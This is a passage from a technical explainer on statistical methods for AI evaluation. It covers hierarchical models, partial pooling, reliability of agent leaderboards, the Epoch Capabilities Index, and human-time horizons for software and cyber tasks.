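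Crossed random effects can separate two sources of variation only if some results share one source but differ in the other. If every developer tests its own AI model only with its own scaffold, no statistical method can separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. A few widely tested AI models and scaffolds can provide the necessary overlap, as C did in the puzzle.

### How far partial pooling moves an estimate

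Random terms produce partial pooling automatically, and in a simple case one can derive its strength. Suppose one AI model's results on some kind of task give log-odds of y, with a sampling variance of s². Suppose also that the true log-odds α of AI models in general follow a normal distribution around a group mean μ, with variance τ². If the sampling error is roughly normal as well, the posterior probability of α is proportional to

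exp(−(y − α)²/2s²) × exp(−(α − μ)²/2τ²)

The most probable value of α is where the slope of the logarithm is zero, which gives (y − α)/s² = (α − μ)/τ². Solving for α gives

α = wy + (1 − w)μ, with w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

The weight w is the share of the estimate that comes from the AI model's own results, and the rest comes from the group. The posterior variance is ws², so pooling also narrows the distribution. For n attempts with a pass rate near one half, s² is about 4/n, which gives these weights:

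| Attempts | τ² = 1 | τ² = 0.1 | τ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

For example, suppose the group's typical pass rate is 40%, τ² is 1 and a new AI model passes three of five tasks. Its estimated pass rate is 51%, about halfway between the group's 40% and its own 60%. If it instead passes 60 of 100 tasks, the estimate is 59%.

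The analyst also has to estimate τ². The observed variance between AI models is roughly τ² plus the average sampling variance s², so subtracting the average s² gives an estimate of τ². With only a few AI models, this estimate is poor, and the prior distribution for τ largely determines the amount of pooling.

### HiBayES in practice

*HiBayES*, the UK AI Security Institute's package, fits hierarchical models to the logs of Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. Luettgau and colleagues' first worked example analyses the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The number of correct answers in each domain has a binomial distribution, and the log-odds of a correct answer in each domain come from a normal distribution whose mean represents overall performance. The posterior mean accuracy was 0.47 for coding (95% interval 0.44 to 0.49) and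 0.84 for reasoning (0.83 to 0.85). A raw average over all the items would be 0.78, because most of them are reasoning items. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains.

The example has thousands of items, so the priors hardly affect the domain estimates, but with fewer items they would. The standard deviation between domains has a half-normal prior with scale 0.1, which gives values above 0.2 a chance of only about 5%, yet coding and reasoning are 1.8 units of log-odds apart. With 20 items per domain, a standard deviation of 0.1 (a τ² of 0.01) would give each domain's own results a weight of about 0.05, and the two estimates would nearly merge. An evaluator who copied these priors into a small agent evaluation, where partial pooling should be most useful, would erase a real difference. Luettgau and colleagues recommend a prior predictive check, which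 would catch the problem. The analyst simulates results from the priors alone and looks at whether they are plausible. Under this prior, simulated domains would almost never differ as much as coding and reasoning do.

After fitting, the package offers several checks on the sampling. Four chains of samples start separately, and the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which should be close to 1, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. Successive samples resemble one another, so the effective sample size estimates how many independent samples would be equally informative. The analyst also looks for divergences, which are warnings that the sampler failed to follow the shape of the posterior distribution. Passing these checks means that the sampler has explored the posterior distribution properly, but the statistical model itself may still be wrong.

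A second example adds GPT-4o and splits each domain into two benchmarks. Its structure is fully nested, so each AI model has its own domain effects and each domain has its own benchmark effects. A hard benchmark therefore gets a separate low estimate for each AI model instead of one shared difficulty. This is adequate when both AI models took the same items, but it couldn't solve the earlier puzzle of A, B and C, which depends on a difficulty common to all three.

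The third example has crossed terms. Luettgau and colleagues tested four AI models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, with up to ten attempts per task and, for two of the AI models, several levels of reasoning effort. They modelled the log-odds of success as the sum of terms for the AI model, the task, GAIA's difficulty grade and the effect of reasoning effort. On most tasks the AI models either passed or failed every attempt, which a binomial distribution with these terms can't easily reproduce. So they used a beta-binomial distribution, in which the success rate for each combination of AI model, task and effort varies around the rate that the equation predicts.

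A parameter φ controls this extra variation, which multiplies the variance of the number of successes in n attempts by 1 + (n − 1)/(φ + 1). If φ is 1, the number of successes in ten attempts has 5.5 times the binomial variance, so the ten attempts give less information than two independent ones. The extra variation corresponds to the three-way interaction, which we can't separate from chance with single attempts. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek added the same kind of term to a hierarchical Rasch model and found a markedly better fit on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on Toolathlon, an agent benchmark.

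*HiBayES* chooses between statistical models using the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well each model would predict new data. WAIC takes a model's fit to the existing data and subtracts a penalty for its effective number of parameters. On GAIA, the beta-binomial model did best, ahead of a binomial model and one that left out reasoning effort. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini on tasks at every difficulty level, but had no clear effect for o1 on the hardest tasks.

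The rule Luettgau and colleagues use to call two AI models equivalent is unsafe. It requires only that the narrower of their 95% intervals lie entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one AI model has passed half of 10,000 attempts and another has passed two of five. The second interval is so wide that it contains the first, yet the second AI model could be far better or far worse. A sounder method uses the posterior distribution of the difference between the two. An evaluator can decide in advance how large a difference must be to matter, then use that distribution to calculate the probability that the real difference is smaller.

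### Resampling as an alternative

A bootstrap also measures uncertainty but doesn't need priors. It repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and records how much the estimate changes. A cluster bootstrap draws whole groups of related results, so that it doesn't treat results within a group as independent. For nested tests, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends drawing scenarios first, then configurations within each scenario, then attempts within each configuration.

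*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical Bayesian models with a cluster bootstrap and two simpler methods. The simpler methods ignored the grouping and gave biased estimates that could lead to false claims of a difference between AI models. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This is an advantage when each attempt is expensive, but stability alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because a strong prior can also keep an estimate stable.

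The bootstrap remains easier to use than a hierarchical model. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks (2025)* notes that prior knowledge can be hard to express as a distribution and that hierarchical models can be harder to compute. However, hierarchical models can include correlations between tasks, which the paper's bootstrap leaves out. A bootstrap is probably sufficient for an average on one large benchmark, but it can't estimate results for combinations of model and task that weren't tested, or separate the effect of an AI model from that of its scaffold.

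### From variance components to reliability

Generalizability theory uses variance components to measure how reliable a comparison is. The first stage estimates the components from existing results, and the second uses them to predict how reliable a test would be with more items or more scaffolds.

Both stages depend on what the evaluator wants to measure. *How many prompts, models, and runs? (2026)* illustrates this with simulated data in which three AI models grade language learners' answers. Repeated runs of the same model with the same prompt agreed almost perfectly, with a median agreement of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the different models disagreed about which answers were better, and this disagreement was the largest source of error. An evaluator who wanted grades that didn't depend on the choice of grader would therefore have been wrong to rely on the agreement between runs.

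Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to agent leaderboards. They asked how reliably a benchmark ranks AI models if the ranking is supposed to hold for other tasks and scaffolds of the same kind. For nᵢ tasks and nₐ scaffolds, the generalizability coefficient is

reliability = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ᵢₘ/nᵢ + σ²ₘₐ/nₐ + σ²ₑ/(nᵢnₐ))

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between AI models, σ²ᵢₘ and σ²ₘₐ are the variances of their interactions with tasks and scaffolds, and σ²ₑ is the residual variance, 3.29. The coefficient equals the squared correlation between the AI models' measured abilities and their abilities across all such tasks and scaffolds. It doesn't include differences in task difficulty, because these affect all the AI models equally if all are tested on the same tasks.

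Suppose the first three variances are all 1, and the evaluator uses 50 tasks and 2 scaffolds. The reliability is 1/(1 + 0.02 + 0.5 + 0.033), or 0.64. The scaffolds contribute the 0.5, which is nearly all of the error. Adding tasks would shrink the 0.02 and the 0.033 but not the 0.5, so it could not raise reliability above 0.67. Using 25 tasks and 4 scaffolds would raise it to 0.76 with the same number of runs.

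*Ask Which, Not How Good (2026)* derives a similar ceiling for benchmarks where AI models grade the answers. If some graders favour some systems, adding more items can't correct that bias.

An evaluator may instead want to rank complete systems, each consisting of an AI model and a particular scaffold. The effects of the scaffold then count as part of what the test measures:

reliability for systems = (σ²ₘ + σ²ₐ + σ²ₘₐ) / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₐ + σ²ₘₐ + (σ²ᵢₘ + σ²ᵢₐ + σ²ₑ)/nᵢ)

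If the scaffold variances σ²ₐ and σ²ᵢₐ are also 1, fifty tasks give a reliability of 0.97, and every remaining source of error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The same leaderboard can therefore rank systems very reliably but AI models only moderately well.

### What agent leaderboards can rank

Hardy and colleagues found this contrast in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which had grown since Kapoor and colleagues' first report. They analysed 29,923 runs by 54 AI models with 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks, counting an AI model run at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. The table gives their central estimates of reliability and the number of different pairs of AI model and scaffold each is based on.

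| Benchmark | Tasks | AI models | Pairs | Systems | AI models only | AI models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 34 | 56 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 17 | 37 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 19 | 25 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 23 | 42 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 24 | 26 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
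| USACO | 307 | 13 | 14 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 21 | 34 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 18 | 30 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 13 | 23 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Reliability is between 0.935 and 0.994 for systems, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for AI models. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability for AI models by less than 0.10 on every benchmark, and by almost nothing on USACO and Online-Mind2Web, the two benchmarks with the most tasks.

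Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similarly the same AI models would rank on the same tasks under two different scaffolds. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the result was 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the findings of scientific papers, and 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web, where they use live websites. Scaffolds mattered most on individual tasks, where the researchers estimated an 84% probability that success varies more with the scaffold than with the AI model. For average performance across tasks, they couldn't tell which mattered more. Changing the scaffold may therefore change which tasks an AI model solves without increasing how many it solves.

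Some of these estimates deserve more caution than others. On USACO, a set of programming-competition problems, only one of the 13 AI models ran with both scaffolds, and on SWE-bench Verified Mini only two did. The data from these two benchmarks therefore contain almost no information about whether a different scaffold would change the ranking, and the low reliability reflects the priors and this lack of information more than any observed change in order. The estimate for Online-Mind2Web has better support because ten of its 13 AI models used both scaffolds, but the 95% interval for agreement between its scaffolds is still wide, from 0.004 to 0.577.

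Two or three scaffolds per benchmark are too few to estimate a variance precisely. In the simulated data of *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the estimated variance between three AI models was 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The finding that more tasks can't make up for a shortage of scaffolds follows from the formula, not from these numbers, but how severe the shortage is on each benchmark remains uncertain.

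Reliability depends on which AI models are compared, so a low value also doesn't mean that the benchmark is badly designed. If the models are all close in ability, σ²ₘ is small and reliability falls, although the same benchmark might easily separate a more varied group. Hardy and colleagues therefore recommend estimating reliability again as new AI models appear.

### Why more benchmarks help

To estimate ability across different kinds of work, Hardy and colleagues fitted all nine benchmarks together. This adds terms for the benchmark and its interactions. Tasks are nested within benchmarks, while AI models are crossed with benchmarks. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the data can't separate each one's general effect from how well it suits that benchmark. The benchmarks are linked by nine AI models that were tested on all of them and one general-purpose scaffold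 that appears on eight.

In the combined fit, differences between tasks and differences between benchmarks each account for about 30% of the variation, while persistent differences between AI models account for about 3%. Spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

The estimated variance components explain most of this gain. The variance between AI models is about 0.61. Models' strengths on particular benchmarks add 0.27 of error variance, how well a model suits a scaffold adds 0.13, and how well it suits a scaffold on a particular benchmark adds 0.30. With one benchmark, one scaffold and unlimited tasks, reliability is 0.61/(0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30), or about 0.46. Using nine benchmarks divides the 0.27 and the 0.30 by nine, which raises reliability to about 0.76. Most of the remaining error is the 0.13, which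 only more scaffolds can reduce. CORE-Bench Hard can reach 0.84 alone because that figure is the reliability for measuring ability on CORE-Bench Hard itself, so strengths specific to that benchmark count as ability rather than error.

Breadth could also save money. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144. As a check, they drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random 500 times and ranked the AI models by average score each time. These rankings had a mean correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from all the tasks, but the top AI model was the same in only 83% of the draws. A small test may therefore order the AI models well overall but fail to identify the most capable one.

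The gain requires benchmarks that separate AI models well. When the researchers left out one benchmark at a time, reliability fell most without CORE-Bench Hard, mainly because of the results from its specialised scaffold. They found the same general pattern in the Harbor Index, a collection of 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks, using nine AI models and four scaffolds.

### Agreement with outside benchmarks

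A ranking can be reliable without measuring the right thing, so Hardy and colleagues compared theirs with rankings from four benchmarks outside the analysis. They used Kendall's τ, the share of AI model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They removed SWE-bench Verified Mini and τ-bench Airline from the analysis before comparing its ranking with those from the larger versions of the same benchmarks, so that the overlap wouldn't inflate the agreement.

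| Outside benchmark | AI models in common | Average score | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 (calling software functions) | 7 | 0.429 | 0.714 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7 | 0.524 | 0.810 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 20 | 0.565 | 0.765 |
| τ²-bench Core (customer service) | 6 | 0.333 | 0.867 |

The mean is 0.463 for the average score and 0.789 for estimated ability, which means that the average score puts about 73% of pairs of AI models in the same order as the outside benchmarks, and estimated ability about 89%. Some of this advantage is expected, because the AI models took different benchmarks with different scaffolds. Three of the four comparisons involve only six or seven AI models, and all four 95% intervals for the difference include zero. Estimated ability also did better in a joint analysis of 52 results from the four benchmarks, by 0.632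 to 0.430. The evidence is encouraging for rankings, but it doesn't test whether the estimates predict actual success rates.

### Rankings and scores

Anyone who compares an AI model's score with a fixed threshold needs the score itself to be reproducible. Effects that are the same for every AI model then count as error, because an easy set of tasks or a good scaffold can carry a score over the threshold without changing any ranks. The coefficient for absolute scores includes them:

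reliability of scores = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + (σ²ᵢ + σ²ᵢₘ)/nᵢ + (σ²ₐ + σ²ₘₐ)/nₐ + (σ²ᵢₐ + σ²ₑ)/(nᵢnₐ))

In the earlier example, where every variance except σ²ₑ equals 1, this coefficient is 0.48 with 50 tasks and 2 scaffolds, while the reliability of the ranking is 0.64. Hardy and colleagues estimated the coefficient on the percentage scale and found it lower than the reliability of the ranking on all nine benchmarks. On several benchmarks, it stayed near zero no matter how many tasks they assumed. They conclude that reliable rankings do not imply reliable scores, and advise against using absolute scores from this leaderboard.

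This is a more serious problem for a risk model than for a leaderboard, because a risk model needs absolute values. The evaluator can avoid part of the problem by limiting the question to one AI model with one scaffold. The scaffold's effects then no longer count as error, and in the example the reliability of the score rises from 0.48 to 0.96. But the score applies only to that scaffold, and an attacker could use a better one.

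## Can AI models that took different benchmarks be placed on one scale?

Two AI models that took different benchmarks can be placed on one scale if enough other AI models took several of those benchmarks. The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each of about 250 AI models a single score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, calculates the index with the two-parameter item response model but treats each benchmark as one item. The units of the index are arbitrary, so other researchers measure an AI model by how long the tasks it can complete would take people.

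### One curve for each benchmark

In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of an AI model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ(x) stands for 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the S-shaped curve of the Rasch model. C is the AI model's capability, which is another name for ability θ. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which corresponds to an item's discrimination.

The slope determines how many index points separate a low score from a high one. The table compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

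| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at index 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at index 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at index 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | 35 | 13 |

For a whole benchmark, the slope partly reflects how much the items vary in difficulty. An AI model needs only a small gain in capability to go from failing most items to passing most of them if they are about equally hard, but the score rises slowly as capability increases if they range from trivial to very hard.

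Epoch AI runs some of the evaluations itself and takes other scores from AI developers and benchmark makers. It includes an AI model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about capability.

### How benchmarks link AI models years apart

The index compares AI models from different years through chains of shared benchmarks. The table shows part of one chain, using data that Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the index. GSM8K has school-level word problems, OTIS Mock AIME has competition problems, and FrontierMath has much harder problems written by mathematicians.

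| AI model | Release | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 11% | | | 96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 82% | 4% | | 122 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | August 2025 | | 87% | 25% | 150 |

LLaMA-7B and GPT-5 have no benchmark in common here, but Gemini 1.5 Flash connects them, as C connected A and B in the puzzle. Its log-odds are 1.5 on GSM8K and −3.2 on the competition problems. If both benchmarks had the same slope, the competition problems would be 4.7 units harder than GSM8K, and GPT-5 would be 8.7 units above LLaMA-7B.

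An estimate from a chain this short would depend heavily on each score. If Gemini 1.5 Flash had scored 2% on the competition problems instead of 4%, the estimated gap would be 0.7 units larger. The full index is less sensitive to any single score because many AI models link the benchmarks, and some benchmarks lie between these in difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. These figures exclude AI models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

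### Anchors and intervals

A scale built from benchmarks has an arbitrary zero and unit, just as a scale built from items does. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so ten points on its index are half the distance between those two AI models.

Despite the anchors, scores can change when Epoch AI adds results or revises its method. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 in data from September 2026 and 152 on a later page, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, although the model itself had not changed. It is therefore safest to compare scores from the same version of the index.

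Epoch AI now estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by drawing samples from their posterior distribution. It assumes that actual scores scatter around the expected score μ with a standard deviation of

2s√(μ(1 − μ))

where s is the benchmark's own noise level, which the fit also estimates. With s at 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50% and 6 points when it is 90%. The published score is the mean of the posterior distribution, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

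The two anchors have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition. Every other AI model's interval describes its position relative to the anchors, so intervals tend to widen with distance from them. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, GPT-5.1 scores 149.6 (interval 148.6 to 150.8), Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8), and StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, an old, weak AI model, scores 54.3 (32.6 to 71.8). GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.7 is too close to Claude Fable 5's to show which is more capable.

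Even these intervals may be too narrow. The fit assumes local independence between benchmarks, but an AI model that is unusually good at programming will beat its expected score on every programming benchmark. The fit treats each of those results as separate evidence of general capability.

### What the index has been tested on

Ho and colleagues first checked the fit of their curves using R², the share of the variation in scores that the curves account for. It averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These figures are optimistic because the curves were fitted to the same scores. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than expected on a benchmark that uses images, which suggests that a single number doesn't fully describe a model's ability.

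The index also tracks progress for much longer than any single benchmark can, since most benchmarks saturate within a few years. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, the best capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They combined this record with data on training compute and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Their range ran from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction, so the central estimate deserves little weight.

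Detecting whether progress has sped up is a more demanding use of a common scale. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the scores of the best AI models over time, let the computer choose the date at which the lines meet, and compared their slopes. In simulated data with moderate noise, this method detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. But in simulations where progress never sped up, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. False alarms are common partly because the computer can place the bend wherever random variation in the scores looks most like a change in slope.

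When the researchers applied the method to real data, they found that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. The ratio of the two rates, 1.95, was just below the threshold of 2 that they had set. A later analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, also found an acceleration in April 2024, with progress 90% faster afterwards. It reported a smaller acceleration, of 40% from October 2024, in a separate measure based on the length of tasks. A false alarm is less likely because both measures show an acceleration, though the dates are six months apart.

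Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. By September 2026, Epoch AI was fitting a separate line to them. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models. Extended to early November 2026, the reasoning-model line gives a score of about 168 for the next record holder, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is at the upper edge of the interval and about five months ahead of the line. It would take two or three more such results to establish a faster trend.

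### What whole-benchmark scores hide

Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores because many benchmarks have no published item-level results, and they preferred a wide range of benchmarks to a narrow set with results for every item. Breadth is valuable, as the reliability estimates for agent leaderboards showed. But an average doesn't show which items an AI model passed or failed, so it rules out several of the checks that an item response model allows.

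An analyst who sees only a benchmark's average score can't find faulty items. If a tenth of the answer keys are wrong, even a perfect AI model will score about 90%, and in the fit, the shortfall will look like difficulty or a shallow slope. The analyst also can't tell why a slope is shallow. The items may cover a wide range of difficulty, which is useful because it separates AI models at many levels. They may instead be ambiguous and only loosely related to ability, which is a defect.

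Averages don't always follow an S-shaped curve either. Suppose half the items in a benchmark have difficulty −3 on the log-odds scale, half have difficulty 3, and the Rasch model holds for each item. An AI model of ability 0 will score 50%, and one of ability 1 will score only 55%, because both get nearly all the easy items right and miss most of the hard ones. If every item had difficulty 0, the score would rise from 50% to 73%. No single S-shaped curve fits a benchmark with such a plateau, so the index would underestimate the progress of AI models on the plateau.

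The weight of each benchmark is arbitrary too. Ho and colleagues point out that if someone split a benchmark at random into two similar halves and entered both, it would count roughly twice as much, although the underlying answers had not changed. An item-level analysis would avoid this problem, since splitting a benchmark doesn't change the number of items. But a benchmark with 16,000 items would then far outweigh one with 50 unless the analyst added a term for the benchmark.

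Finally, the equation has no term for the scaffold, the software around the AI model. Epoch AI runs its own evaluations consistently, but outside scores often come from different scaffolds for different AI models. Some of the scaffold's effect may therefore be counted as capability or noise.

### Are equal steps on the scale equal steps in capability?

Arguably, nothing in the data makes the 10 points from 120 to 130 on the index equal to the 10 points from 150 to 160, although they look the same on a straight-line graph. The scores determine the order of the AI models and the expected results, but many different scales would reproduce those results.

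A change of variable shows this. Replace every capability C with c = exp(C), and every difficulty D with d = exp(D). The equation becomes

score = c^α / (c^α + d^α)

and predicts exactly the same score for every AI model on every benchmark. But distances are now different. If C rises by a steady 0.55 a year, c grows by 73% a year. Starting from 1, it reaches 1.7 after one year, 3.0 after two and 5.2 after three, so its yearly gains get larger. Progress is steady on one scale and accelerating on the other, and no benchmark result can show which scale is right.

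Epoch AI accepts that an index value is abstract on its own, so it converts each value back into expected benchmark scores. In the earlier table, going from 140 to 150 means an expected gain of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. These expected scores don't depend on the choice of scale, so the conversion answers the objection for anyone who wants to know how an AI model would do on those benchmarks.

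Claims about the speed of progress depend on distances along the scale, so they can change with the choice of scale. Epoch AI's finding that progress nearly doubled in speed is true on the scale it used but might be false on another. A sudden bend in the graph is harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a gradual one, because a smooth change of scale can't remove a sharp corner. But such a change can alter the ratio of the slopes on either side when they are measured over long periods.

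The conversion is also only an average over AI models, so models with the same index value can score very differently on the same benchmark. In the data published with the earlier version of the index, Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning, o3-mini at medium effort and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash all have index values of 138.6, but they scored 40%, 64% and 73% on the competition problems. This variation matters a good deal for risk models, which need predictions for even more specific tasks.

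### Human working time as a unit

A measure in hours is easier to interpret than one in index points. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, rates each task by the time that a person with relevant expertise needs to complete it. It then fits a curve for each AI model:

log-odds of success = β(ln h − ln t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the AI model's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. The parameter β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

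The curve resembles the two-parameter model, with ln h as ability and ln t as difficulty. However, human timings fix each task's difficulty before any AI model attempts it, so evaluators can fit each AI model separately, and adding a new one does not change the others' horizons. The curve also has one β per AI model instead of one discrimination parameter per item.

A 50% chance of success is too low for many purposes, so evaluators also report the horizon at 80%, which is h × exp(−1.39/β). If two AI models both have a 50% horizon of two hours, but one has a β of 1 and the other a β of 0.5, their 80% horizons are 30 minutes and less than 8 minutes, respectively.

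Time horizons agree fairly well with the index. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using about 60% of the AI models, and tested it on the rest. The line had an R² of 0.85. They could do the same with 18 individual benchmarks, and the median R² of those fits was 0.62. On the capability line, the yearly capability gain of 0.55 units corresponds to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long.

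The method's main drawbacks are that human timings are expensive and vary from person to person, and that it relies on a strong assumption that tasks which take people equally long are equally hard for AI models. Many tasks violate this assumption, because AI models do some long tasks easily and fail at some short ones.

### Estimating difficulty first and adding the time later

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested whether tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI models. They fitted the two-parameter model to passes and failures on individual tasks, with results for 51% of the model-task pairs. The tasks included the 170 that METR had timed, along with software repair, machine-learning competitions, professional work and cybersecurity challenges. In this step, they estimated difficulty from the AI models' results alone, without using human times.

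The researchers then compared the estimated difficulty of METR's tasks with the time people take to complete them. Difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of that time, with an R² of 0.81. People took about 2.26 times as long for each extra unit of difficulty. An analyst can use this line to estimate how long an untimed task would take people, or to convert an AI model's ability into a time horizon.

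The item response scale and the logarithm of human time are separate ways to space out the tasks, and they agree. This is a reason to prefer the item response scale to its exponential version, at least if every doubling of human time counts as an equal step. Whether going from one minute to two is as large an advance as going from one week to two is a matter of judgement.

An R² of 0.81 is less impressive than it sounds, because METR's tasks run from single computer operations to research engineering that takes hours, and even a rough relationship gives a high R² over such a wide range. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges not used to fit the line, the R² was 0.45, although 92.3% of the estimated times were between half and twice the actual ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the median estimates rose across the four completion-time bands that human annotators had assigned. They also matched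 those bands better than estimates by two AI models that had read the task descriptions.

Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench challenges that no AI model had solved, because their difficulty is hard to estimate. The line therefore has no data from the hardest challenges, where a safety evaluator would most like to use it. METR's approach has an advantage here, since evaluators can time people on a task before any AI model can do it.

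The choice of tasks affects the ranking as well. Liu and colleagues ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index ranked it below. They suspect the rankings differ because they used different benchmarks.

### Cyber time horizons and doubling times

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), applies the same idea to cyberattacks. Its tasks require an AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed experts completing over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports the horizon at 80% success and allows each attempt 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

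In November 2025, the institute estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, counted from late 2024. Leaving out any one AI model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The newer AI models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend.

How far they exceeded it is unclear, because they had reached the limit of the test. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five. Estimating the point where success drops to 80% requires failures as well as successes, so the upper ends of both intervals are very high. Without the token limit, the institute can't calculate a horizon. The token limit keeps results comparable over time, but it also means they understate what an attacker with a larger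 budget could do.

The table lists several estimates of how fast time horizons double.

| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Mostly software | 50% | 7 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Mixed | 50% | 6 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | 4.7 months |
| AISI's analysis of METR's data, May 2026 | Mostly software | 80% | 4.2 months |
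| METR, November 2026 | Mostly software | 50% | 3.6 months |

The latest figure comes from METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which also reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Estimated doubling times have fallen partly because the estimates cover different periods. METR's first estimate averaged over several years of slower progress, while the institute's analysis begins with the first reasoning models in late 2024. Still, the recent estimates for software and cyber tasks are close, even though they come from different tasks and partly different AI models.

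Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 7 months grows about 11-fold, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 100-fold.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used its own version of the index in safety decisions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for automated AI research. An AI model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to the automation of research. Anthropic counts a doubling of the pace as dramatic. An index of capability over time seems well suited to testing for such a doubling.

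Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview introduced this measurement. Anthropic combined its own unpublished results with Epoch AI's public data, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks in total. Few models and benchmarks appear in both datasets, so the scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

Anthropic then took its best AI model at each point in time, split this record at a chosen breakpoint and fitted a straight line to each part. The slope ratio, which is the later line's slope divided by the earlier line's, ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 across three breakpoints, one at each of the three preceding AI models.

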